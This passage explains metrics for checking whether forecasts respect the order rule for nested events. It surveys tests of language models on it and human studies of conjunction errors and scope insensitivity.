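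A more practical objection is that rounding can magnify an inversion, though it can't create one because it never reverses the order of two numbers. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%. Suppose a model's unrounded probabilities are 0.326 for the inner event and 0.324 for the outer one. Rounded to the nearest 5%, they become 0.35 and 0.30, which score 0.003 and pass easily. Unrounded probabilities of 0.026 and 0.024, which also differ by 0.002, would become 0.05 and 0 and score 0.051, five times the cut-off.

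The extra weight on low-probability pairs is therefore useful if the questions concern rare events and the forecaster distinguishes between 1% and 5%. If a model rounds coarsely, much of its score may reflect rounding, and the tester would do better to use the squared-error version or report those pairs separately.

### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also offer a metric that treats a small inversion as possible bad luck. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports the share of simulations in which an event happens. If the true probability is t, the reported share has a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/n). When two nested events are equally likely, separate batches of simulations will often put them slightly out of order. The metric compares the gap with the amount of noise to expect:

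violation = (p − q) / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001) if p is above q, and 0 otherwise

The 0.001 prevents division by zero if the forecaster gives 1 to the inner event and 0 to the outer one. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and reject a gap of more than 2.58 standard deviations, the usual limit for a two-sided test at the 99% level. Dividing 2.58 by the square root of 400 gives a cut-off of 0.129. The bridge forecasts of 0.40 and 0.30 score 0.149, or about three standard deviations, so they fail the check.

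The figure of 400 only controls how strict the test is. It doesn't estimate any model's noise, so exceeding the cut-off doesn't mean 99% confidence that a particular model is inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues chose their settings so that the results would resemble those of the arbitrage metric on simple examples, and they note that a different limit might suit one-sided tests. The order rule can be broken in only one direction, and a one-sided test at the 99% level would use 2.33 standard deviations, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.116.

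The metric also assumes that the errors in the two forecasts are independent. A forecaster who used the same 400 simulations for both questions could never produce an inversion, because every simulated future with a bridge by 2028 also has one by 2030. So the allowance for noise makes sense only for a forecaster who works out each answer separately.

The table gives the size of five inversions under each measure. The last two columns also show whether each pair passes at the cut-offs used by Paleka and colleagues.

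| Inner and outer forecasts | Drop | Arbitrage with squared error | Arbitrage with logarithms | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0111, fails | 0.149, fails |
| 0.40 and 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.0041 | 0.0089, passes | 0.133, fails |
| 0.11 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0571, fails | 0.303, fails |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.0158, fails | 0.166, fails |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0101, fails | 0.096, passes |

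The logarithmic and frequentist metrics mostly agree, since both divide the gap by a quantity that shrinks near 0 and 1. The frequentist cut-off is slightly stricter in the middle of the range and more lenient at the very bottom, partly because the 0.001 matters most when the other terms are tiny.

### Rank correlation for quantities

None of these formulas applies directly to the monotonicity test in Fluri and colleagues, which asked for quantities such as sprint records and numbers of climbers. A drop of 0.1 means one thing in seconds and another in people. Their solution was to ignore the size of the numbers and look only at their order. They asked for forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the forecasts and the years. It is 1 if the forecasts rise in step with the years and −1 if they fall throughout. For quantities that should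 fall, such as record times, they reversed the years. The violation is:

violation = (1 − ρ)/2

This measure runs from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues call a violation strong if it exceeds 0.2. When all five forecasts differ, the formula reduces to Σd²/40, where d is how many places a forecast is from its correct position. Swapping two neighbours moves each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the violation is 0.05.

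The table applies the measure to some possible forecasts of the men's 100 m record, in seconds.

| 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040 | Consistent? | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.58, 9.55, 9.56, 9.50, 9.45 | No | 0.05 |
| 9.58, 9.40, 9.57, 9.35, 9.30 | No | 0.05 |
| 9.56, 9.57, 9.58, 9.50, 9.45 | No | 0.20 |
| 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.55, 9.55 | Yes | 0.067 |
| 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.55 | Yes | 0.146 |
| 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.58, 9.58 | Yes | Undefined |

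The first two rows get the same score, although the record gets worse by 0.01 seconds in one and by 0.17 seconds in the other. Both scores are far below the cut-off for a strong violation. The third row, in which the record gets worse two consecutive times, reaches the cut-off but does not exceed it. A single misplaced forecast counts as a strong violation only if it is at least three places from where it belongs.

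A record can stand for many years, so it is sensible to repeat a forecast of 9.58. But Spearman's method gives tied forecasts the same average rank while the years keep rising, so the correlation falls below 1 and the measure shows a violation where there is none. These consistent forecasts score worse than some inconsistent ones. If the forecast never changes, calculating the correlation requires dividing by zero, so the tester has to decide separately to count it as consistent.

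With five dates, the highest score for a consistent forecast that changes at all is 0.146. The share of forecasts scoring above 0.2 therefore includes no false alarms of this kind, but it misses many real errors. The average violation, which Fluri and colleagues also report, is harder to interpret because it mixes real errors with harmless ties.

Whether a mistake counts as a strong violation also depends on the number of dates. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts scores 0.05 with five dates, 0.10 with four and 0.25 with three, so the swap would be a strong violation in a chain of three. The bridge chain has four forecasts and would score 0.10, which happens to equal its total drop.

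Counting the chains with any movement in the wrong direction would avoid the problem with ties. To measure size as well, a tester could add up the wrong-way movements and divide by the width of the forecaster's own prediction interval, which shows how large a change the forecaster considers plausible. The current value would be a poor choice of divisor, because an error of 2% would be huge for a sprint record but minor for a count of climbers.

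### Choosing a measure and a cut-off

Someone looking for any error needs only to list every inversion and sort the list by size, since a cut-off would hide some of them. The main risk is spending time on noise, and asking each question several times reduces that risk. Fluri and colleagues asked each question three or six times, depending on the model's randomness setting, and used the median answer. An inversion that remains between the medians is more likely to reflect the model's usual answers than a single unusual one.

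Ranking models requires measuring the size of their violations, and the average violation is a safer measure than the share of pairs above a cut-off. Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs of nested questions. The first gives 0.54 to every inner event and 0.46 to every outer one, so every pair is inverted but scores 0.0064 on the arbitrage metric. The second orders 95 pairs correctly and gives 0.60 to the inner event and 0.40 to the outer one in the other five, which score 0.041 each. At a cut-off of 0.01, the first model has no failures and the second has five, but the second's average violation is about a third as large (0.0020 against 0.0064).

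The arbitrage metric also uses the same unit for every kind of consistency check, so a tester can add a model's violations of the order rule to its violations on negated questions, as Paleka and colleagues do. If the test covers only monotonicity, the average drop is easier to explain and almost as informative, except for rare events. Whatever the measure, the models being compared should answer the same questions, because chains with wide gaps between dates are easier to keep in order.

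A tester can base a cut-off on the model's own noise by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how far the answers spread. Fluri and colleagues ran a control like this for their rewording test, asking each question four times in identical words. A cut-off set this way helps to explain one model's errors, but it is a bad way to compare models, since the noisiest would get the most lenient cut-off. Fluri and colleagues also argue that a model whose answers contradict each other shouldn't be trusted in high-stakes settings, even if randomness is the only cause. Paleka and colleagues are more tolerant, and say that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not completely flawed. A comparison could use one fixed cut-off for every model and also report results at a stricter and a looser one, to show whether the choice matters.

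Training works by small adjustments, so a measure used to train a model for consistency has to change slightly when the forecasts do. The share of pairs in order does not, because it stays at 2/3 while the 2028 forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.31 and jumps to 1 only when the inversion disappears. The arbitrage metric changes smoothly, but its gradient shrinks as the gap closes and can become extremely large when the outer forecast is near zero. The hinge, which Yuan and colleagues use as a training penalty for chains, has the same gradient for every inversion until the inversion is gone. But the gradient drops to zero as soon as the two forecasts are equal, so the hinge on its own could leave the forecast for the bridge at 0.35 for both 2028 and 2030, which implies no chance of it opening in between.

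## Language models asked each question separately

One person may ask a chatbot whether a bridge will open by 2028, and another may ask the same chatbot whether it will open by 2030. Their sessions share only the model. Researchers imitate this by using a fresh session for each question in a chain, so the model can't adjust one forecast to fit the others.

### Sports records and running totals

Fluri and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2023, on the March 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In each of 50 series of questions, they asked the models to predict a quantity, not a probability, for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The series covered sports records, the number of people who have accomplished some feat, and running totals such as the number of new medicines approved by the FDA, the US drug regulator. The researchers wrote some of the questions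 themselves and had GPT-4 write others, which they filtered by hand. They regard the failure rates they measured as conservative, because GPT-4 may find its own questions easier than questions written by people.

The prompt included one worked example, about how many people will have climbed all 14 of the world's 8,000-metre peaks by 2030. It started from 44 climbers in 2021, added 2.5 a year for nine years and answered 67. The models had to reason in writing in the same way before giving a number. Fluri and colleagues took the median of three runs at temperature 0 and of six at temperature 0.5. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Even at 0, these models sometimes gave different answers.)

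| Model | Temperature | Series with a strong violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 42% (21 of 50) | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 26% (13 of 50) | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 16% (8 of 50) | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 12% (6 of 50) | 0.11 |

A series with just two neighbouring forecasts swapped scores well below the 0.2 cut-off for a strong violation, so the share of series with any error may have been much higher than the share with strong violations.

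Fluri and colleagues plot four of GPT-4's series: the women's 800 m record, the men's javelin record, solo treks to the North and South Poles, and new FDA medicines. Three of the four move in the wrong direction at some point. The plot rescales all four to a common range and the paper doesn't give the values, so a reader can't tell whether a record got worse by a hundredth of a second or several seconds.

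The climbing example gives some idea of how much the assumptions must have differed between sessions. Growth in that example is estimated at 2 to 3 climbers a year. A model that assumed 3 a year when asked about 2032 and 2 a year when asked about 2036 would answer 77 and 74, an impossible fall. But rates between 2 and 3 can at most reverse the order of the forecasts for two neighbouring dates. The invented series 55, 62, 70, 54 and 90 scores 0.30, which would count as a strong violation. Four of these forecasts imply between 2.4 and 2.8 new climbers a year, while the one for 2036 implies only 0.7.

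For totals that grow steadily, then, a strong violation means that the model gave seriously conflicting answers. For sports records it may not, because if a model expects a record to barely change for 15 years, differences of a few hundredths of a second can completely scramble the order.

Medians reduce the effect of randomness but don't remove it. Fluri and colleagues also used a fuller control, repeating each question in identical words, but they did this for the rewording check and not for monotonicity. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 6% of the questions produced a strong violation when the wording was identical, compared with around 30% when it differed, so randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

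For monotonicity, they show only the spread of GPT-4's six answers to each question in the four plotted series. In some, a line that never moves in the wrong direction could pass through the spread of answers at every date. In at least one, no such line exists, so randomness of that size can't explain the error.

### Questions that imply other questions

Paleka and colleagues used their Consequence check to test the order rule on probabilities. The forecasting-site questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Both these questions and those generated from news articles resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Articles about things that have happened tend to produce questions with the answer yes, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of the news questions to be about other people, places or organizations.

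The study covered eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. In some set-ups the model replied with only a number, and in others it reasoned first. None included a web search.

Paleka and colleagues give a full breakdown for o1-mini, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows its failure rates on some of the checks, based on their cut-off of 0.01 on the arbitrage metric.

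| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The implied event is at least as likely | 27% | 18% |
| And | "Both happen" is no likelier than either event alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get equal probabilities | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |

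An equality check, such as the one for negation, fails if the forecasts differ in either direction, while an order check, such as Consequence, fails only if they differ in the forbidden one. A forecaster who picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would fail about 84% of the negation pairs at this cut-off, but only 42% of the Consequence pairs. The results therefore don't show that o1-mini understood implication better than negation.

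In the Paraphrase results for the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini gave clearly different probabilities to two wordings of the same question 56% of the time. If it had treated the broader question as just another wording of the narrower one, about half of those differences would have gone in the forbidden direction, for a failure rate of 28%. The actual rate was 27%, so the fact that one event was broader seems to have barely helped the model on these questions.

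On the news questions, the same reasoning predicts a failure rate of about 26%. The actual rate was 18%, so the model did benefit there. This comparison is rough because nested questions differ in content as well as wording, which may make the answers vary more.

Two details of the set-up could have added failures unrelated to forecasting. The prompt contained a backwards instruction to give a small probability if a "no" seemed unlikely. A capable model would probably interpret this as intended, but one misreading can turn a forecast of 0.9 into 0.1. GPT-4o mini could also have picked out the wrong number when it extracted the final probability from o1-mini's written answer.

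The failure rate for Consequence combines all kinds of implication, so it doesn't show whether o1-mini failed more often on deadlines than on thresholds. For tests of newer models, Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 groups of questions covering all ten of their checks. They built these groups from 900 questions that resolve in 2028.

### Claims made more specific or more general

The order rule also applies to claims that aren't about the future. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested it on uncertain claims about science, history and other subjects. They call the rule monotonicity and split it into two tasks. A more specific version of a claim must get a lower probability than the original ("specialisation"), and a more general version must get a higher one ("generalisation").

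One of their claims is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Changing "higher" to "higher or equal" makes the claim more general. Adding that left-handed people are more than twice as tall would make it more specific, but Freedman and Toni avoided additions like this because any model would give the resulting claim a probability near zero. The comparison would be too easy to reveal much.

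GPT-4o wrote the claims and their variants, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They tested six models on 400 claims and GPT-4o on 100. In the simplest version of the test, they asked for each probability five times and took the mean. On average, the seven models put 58% of the specialised claims and 72% of the generalised claims in the right order. GPT-4o scored 66% and 74%. The weakest model, Google's Gemma 7B, scored 45% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

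These figures make the models look worse than the order rule alone would, because Freedman and Toni count ties as failures. They argue that the variants always add or remove some real possibility, so the probabilities can never be exactly equal. They are right about the claims, but a model that answers in round numbers will often give the same figure to two claims whose probabilities differ by only a point or two, which is imprecise but doesn't reverse their order.

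They also used a method that rarely produces ties. They averaged the five numbers the model was most likely to write, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. In one example, the model was 80% likely to write 95 and 18% likely to write 90, with small chances of three other numbers, so the average was 94. With this method, the share of GPT-4o's answers in the right order rose from 66% to 76% for specialised claims and from 74% to 83% for generalised ones. Some of the original failures were therefore probably ties, but about a quarter of the specialised claims still failed.

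All seven models did worse on specialisation than on generalisation, which is odd because the original claim is itself a generalisation of the specialised one. Perhaps added detail makes a claim sound more believable. GPT-4o may also have tended to widen claims by more than it narrowed them, which would make the generalised versions easier to put in order.

### Stock returns and the models of 2026

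*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt gave the model an unnamed stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. The researchers measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four bands: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more.

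Combining the bands in every possible way gives 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. These events form 36 nested pairs. For instance, a return of at least 1 is also a return of at least 0. The model answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session, and the researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

Andrews had proposed their measure of incoherence a month earlier, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). It is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee if the stakes added up to 1. It also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. If it is 0.01, the closest coherent set of probabilities differs from the forecasts by 0.01 on the event where they differ most.

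The measure covers all the rules of probability, so forecasts can count as incoherent without an inversion. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. These forecasts pass a monotonicity check, since both narrower events got lower probabilities than the broader one. But the two narrower events' probabilities add up to 0.7833, when they should add up to 0.8167. A bettor can exploit the gap of about 0.033 by staking a third on each of the three events, for a guaranteed profit of 0.011.

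Andrews and Sarkar don't say how often the order rule failed, but their measure limits how large the inversions could have been. If the measure is e and A is nested in B, the forecast for A can be at most e above its coherent value, and the forecast for B at most e below its own. A's coherent value is no higher than B's, so A's forecast can exceed B's by at most 2e.

GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run, averaged 0.0021, so its largest inversions averaged no more than 0.4 percentage points. In 94 of the 100 cases, its measure was below 0.01, so the largest inversion in each averaged at most two points over five runs. Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, had the highest average of the 15 models, at 0.1994. Its largest inversions could have averaged as much as 40 points, but there may have been none, because errors in sums could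 account for the whole figure.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of every newer model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their more detailed experiments because they had seen signs of this in early trials on other data. They caution that the ranking might change if the questions were asked differently, and that stock returns may not be representative of other subjects. The prompt supplied all the relevant figures, so a model could answer largely by counting past returns, which it couldn't do for questions about wars or elections.

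The results for the order rule alone come from older models, such as GPT-4, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and from GPT-5.1, whose forecasts Yuan and colleagues tested before correcting them. Andrews and Sarkar's results for 2026 models are for coherence as a whole.

One of the additional experiments on GPT-OSS-120B helps to separate the order of probabilities from their addition. It compared two sets of eight questions about two stocks, A and B. In both sets, four questions were about the bands for stock A, and four were about whether A and B would both fall in particular bands. Each joint event is nested in one of the events for stock A, so each set contained four such pairs. In one set, the four joint events also made up the whole of one event for stock A, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability.

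That extra requirement raised the measure by 0.001 on average. When the joint questions concerned the same stock on two different days, a similar requirement raised it by 0.002, as much as the model's average on the 14 original questions. This suggests that addition causes much of the measured incoherence.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's answers averaged 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times its next-day figure. The distance in time may not explain the difference, because these prompts were also longer and told the model to assume the stock would still be listed. The questions are also not nested across dates, since each concerns a single day.

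### Random variation and sensitivity to wording

The evidence suggests that random variation between answers is only a minor cause of inversions. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time. Averaging the five answers before checking for coherence helped only modestly. In the rewording control by Fluri and colleagues, randomness also explained only a small part of the strong violations.

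GPT-3.5-turbo, however, had strong violations in 21 of the 50 series at temperature 0 and 13 at temperature 0.5, although more randomness might be expected to increase violations. The way the medians were taken may explain the difference. At temperature 0, each median came from three nearly identical answers. At 0.5, it came from six answers that could follow different lines of reasoning, so one strange line had less effect. Some of the gap may also be luck, and Fluri and colleagues see no significant effect of temperature overall.

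A model can also give the same answers each time but be sensitive to how the questions are worded. It might always answer 0.40 to "by 2028" and 0.30 to "by 2030", yet a small change in the wording of either question might reverse the order. Rewording the questions would reveal this sensitivity, which repeating them would miss. At temperature 0, GPT-4's answers to four wordings of the same question differed by more than 20 percentage points for 12.5% of questions. The close match between o1-mini's Paraphrase and Consequence failures on forecasting-site questions also suggests that sensitivity to wording causes many inversions. If so, averaging over several wordings of each question should prevent more inversions than averaging over repeats.

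### Rounding and different evidence

Rounding can create an inversion if the model rounds only one of the two forecasts, but not if it rounds both in the same way. Suppose its unrounded probabilities are 0.46 for the inner event and 0.47 for the outer one. If it rounds only the second to the nearest 5%, it reports 0.46 and 0.45. An inversion created this way is at most 2.5 points, which is far too small to fail the check used by Paleka and colleagues, except near 0 and 1.

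Other evidence counts against rounding as a major cause. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's violations on probability questions were far too large for rounding to be a significant factor. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which limits the effect of rounding on their measure to 0.00005, about a fortieth of GPT-OSS-120B's average. Rounding does cause ties, but they matter only in tests that count them as failures, as Freedman and Toni's does.

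Different evidence can't be the whole explanation for incoherent forecasts, though it is a plausible cause in systems that search the web. The models in Paleka and colleagues had no search tool, and Andrews and Sarkar gave every session the same figures, yet the forecasts were still incoherent.

These experiments leave open how much separate searches add to the failure rate. A researcher could measure this by running each chain twice, once with a separate search for each question and once with a single set of articles for the whole chain, using a separate session for each question both times. The difference between the two failure rates would be the effect of searching separately.

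### Judging each question by its own story

The remaining explanation is that a model reasons about each question separately, without accounting for how the answer should change with the date or threshold. It might base a 2028 forecast of 0.40 on the builder's schedule, and a 2030 forecast of 0.30 on cost overruns and a coming election. Each argument could sound reasonable, but the cost overruns should have lowered the 2028 forecast as well.

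The prompts may encourage this. For probability questions, Fluri and colleagues used a worked example about whether China's CO2 emissions would peak before 2030. The sample answer listed some reasons for yes and some for no, then gave a probability of 90%. It did not discuss how likely a peak would be by an earlier or later date.

Paleka and colleagues connect the monotonicity test to scope insensitivity, a human bias in which people's judgements respond too little to the size of what they are judging. If a forecast hardly depends on whether the deadline is 2028 or 2030, small differences in the story can determine which date gets the higher probability.

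Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which Andrews and Sarkar made the same change to the prompt for all 14 questions. Telling GPT-OSS-120B the name of the company made its forecasts less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less coherent. Since every session saw the same headline, the sessions must have used it differently. Supplying a table of how often past returns had fallen in each band made the forecasts more coherent, perhaps because it gave every session the same starting point. Telling the model to count the returns itself made the forecasts much less coherent, possibly because it counted differently from one session to the next.

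Incoherence also rose when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. It rose most, up to about tenfold, when the prompt said that the user felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

These effects may be weak evidence of inversions, though. Suppose the 70% remark pulls every forecast halfway towards 0.70. Nested events at 0.10 and 0.20 move to 0.40 and 0.45, still in order. An event at 0.10 and its opposite at 0.90 move to 0.40 and 0.80, which add up to 1.20 instead of 1. The pull would cause inversions only if it were stronger for some questions than for others.

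Andrews and Sarkar also found that the incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt. The model could therefore give coherent forecasts for these events, but didn't when asked the questions one at a time.

A test outside forecasting fits this explanation too. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on a few facts such as age, charge and number of previous convictions. They then made each suspect's record better or worse and asked again. At temperature 0, the model was inconsistent for only 78 suspects (5%), for example refusing bail on the original record but granting it, or saying it was undecided, on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of facts, which let the model apply a simple rule. Having few facts also gives the model less material for a different story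 each time. But the model could answer only yes, no or undecided, so the test could not detect small reversals that would show up in probabilities.

A more direct test would start from pairs of questions whose probabilities a model has already put in the wrong order. The model would answer the "by 2030" question again after being shown the reasoning it wrote for "by 2028", without the final number. If the inversions occur because the model makes up a separate story for each question, most of them should disappear.

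## What changes when the questions are seen together

A forecaster who is asked the questions separately doesn't see the "by 2028" forecast when answering "by 2030", so only the beliefs behind the two answers can keep them in order. Joint questioning shows the forecaster the whole chain at once. Someone who has just written 0.40 for 2028 can see that 0.30 is too low for 2030 and write 0.45 instead, without having thought about what might happen to the bridge in 2029. Joint questioning therefore partly tests whether the forecaster notices that one event includes the other.

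People remember their earlier answers, so psychologists who want independent answers put each question to a different group. Any inversion is then between the averages of two groups, and no single person has contradicted themselves.

### Forecasts from separate groups

In April 1982, for *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to forecast events in 1983. Half judged how likely a flood somewhere in North America was to drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged how likely an earthquake in California was to cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The students chose from nine answers, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

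That July the researchers used the same design at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's answers, an average that a few very high answers can't dominate.

| Forecasters | Broader event | Mean | More detailed event | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |
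| Professionals | The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Professionals | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

In all three pairs, the more detailed event got the higher probability, and the differences were statistically significant. The professionals rated an invasion followed by a suspension more than three times as likely as a suspension for any reason, though the gap was only a third of a percentage point. If a single forecaster had given probabilities of 0.0047 and 0.0014, the pair would score 0.001 on the arbitrage metric. That is a tenth of the cut-off that Paleka and colleagues used, so a language model that made the same mistake would pass their check.

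Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Relations would very probably break down if Russia invaded Poland, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. A narrower category can come to mind more easily than the broader one that contains it. Given 60 seconds, students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

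The professionals' forecasts may be defensible, because the order rule requires both groups to have the same information in mind. The mention of Poland may have alerted one group to a danger that the other had overlooked. The oil result fits this account. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the gap was smaller there because a large fall in consumption makes people think of a price rise anyway. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so analysts in July 1982 would have known about the crisis. The group that wasn't reminded of it seems not to have used what it knew. If so, its forecast for the broader event was too low, whether or not the other group's forecast was too high.

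### When the same people judge both events

Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one version of these forecasts. With other problems, they showed people both versions and expected them to notice the overlap and correct themselves. The most famous of these problems describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

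In this problem and a similar one about a man named Bill, 88% of participants ranked the narrower statement above the broader one. The average ranks were about the same as when separate groups each saw only one of the two statements. Doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability did only slightly better than undergraduates who had taken none. When the researchers cut the list to just the broader and narrower statements, 85% of 142 undergraduates still chose the feminist bank teller as more probable.

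Experts made the same error in their own field. Practising physicians ranked, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. They tended to rank the combination of shortness of breath, a typical symptom, and partial paralysis, an untypical one, above partial paralysis alone. Over five such problems, physicians broke the rule in 91% of cases on average. They knew the rule but hadn't applied it. When the researchers confronted another 24 physicians with their errors, the physicians didn't defend them, and most looked dismayed.

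Other wordings made the rule much easier to apply. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't exceed the first.

| What the students estimated | Share who put the narrower group higher |
|---|---|
| The two percentages | 65% |
| The same, after estimating the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
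| The number of men out of 100 in each group | 25% |
| The same, after estimating the number of men over 55 | 11% |

For dates and thresholds, the most relevant result comes from a problem about a student who runs the mile and whose best time this season is 4:06. Ninety-six Stanford students ranked a list of outcomes by how likely they were, and nobody ranked a mile under 4:00 as more likely than a mile under 4:06. Yet 76% of them wrongly ranked "the second half-mile under 1:55 and the whole mile under 4:00" above at least one of its two parts.

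People who see two thresholds of the same quantity side by side apparently put their probabilities in the right order. They make mistakes when the narrower event is the broader one plus a detail that improves the story. A low failure rate on thresholds shown together is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster would answer the Poland question correctly.

### How people understand the question

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 1999 that many people who fail the Linda problem aren't making an error in probability. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by what one has just heard. Readers who assume the researcher described Linda for a reason will look for an interpretation that makes the description matter, and on such an interpretation the feminist bank teller is a sensible choice. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*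 reviews Gigerenzer's related claim that many biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tested a version of this objection in 1983, using a bet described without mentioning probability. Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't appear unless the shorter one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a more typical share of greens.

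The word "probability" can't be the whole explanation, because 56% of students still made the error when they chose which statement about Linda to bet on. But the word may well contribute, since 85% made the error when they chose the more probable statement. Tversky and Kahneman suggest instead that the rate fell because betting draws attention to the cases in which one ticket pays and the other doesn't. The evidence from the health survey is also mixed. Asking for numbers of men removed most of the errors, but a quarter of the students still made one.

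The objection has less force against the Istanbul forecasts. The professionals gave their answers on a scale of percentages, and forecasting was their job.

Asking the questions together can also create a misreading that asking them separately avoids. A person who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. A forecaster who sees "by 2028" and "by 2030" together might read the second as "in 2029 or 2030". On that reading, 0.40 for the first and 0.15 for the second are consistent. Tversky and Kahneman found little sign of this misreading in the Linda problem, because 57% of students still made the conjunction error when the broader statement read "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Question writers can easily prevent the misreading for deadlines by writing "by the end of 2030, including any earlier date".

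### Three months or six

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report an experiment on deadlines. It concerned the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, whose regime was then fighting a rebellion. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and a separate group estimated the chance that it would fall within six. (In a talk, Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the periods as six and twelve months.)

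The researchers ran the experiment with both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year in tournaments, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, where thousands of people predicted world events (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *How generalizable is good judgment?*).

The first two rows of the table give the forecasts from the book, and the others follow from them by arithmetic.

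| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Regime falls within three months | 40% | 15% |
| Regime falls within six months | 41% | 24% |
| Regime falls in months four to six | 1% | 9% |
| Regime falls in months four to six, given that it survives the first three | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| Six-month forecast if the risk stayed constant | 64% | 28% |

Both pairs pass the monotonicity check. But the ordinary forecasters' answers imply that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and, if it survived them, less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. The risk could drop over time, since a government that gets through a crisis may be safer afterwards, but a drop that steep would need a special reason, such as a decisive battle due within weeks. The forecasters much more likely gave about the same answer whatever the period. If the risk had been constant,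 41% over six months would have meant about 23% over three, so the three-month figure could be far too high. The six-month figure could instead be far too low, and the check doesn't show which is wrong.

Kahneman had predicted this result. When people are asked how likely the regime is to fall within a certain time, they tend to weigh the arguments for and against its falling, which are much the same for three months as for six. Tetlock teaches forecasters to connect this error with two others in which people also swap a hard question for an easier one. One is rating a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than a flood from any cause, and the other is valuing wildlife at nearly the same amount however much of it is at stake.

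The Assad question is an unusually stark example. In the other cases from the same research, ordinary forecasters responded to the size of what they were judging, but less than they should have.

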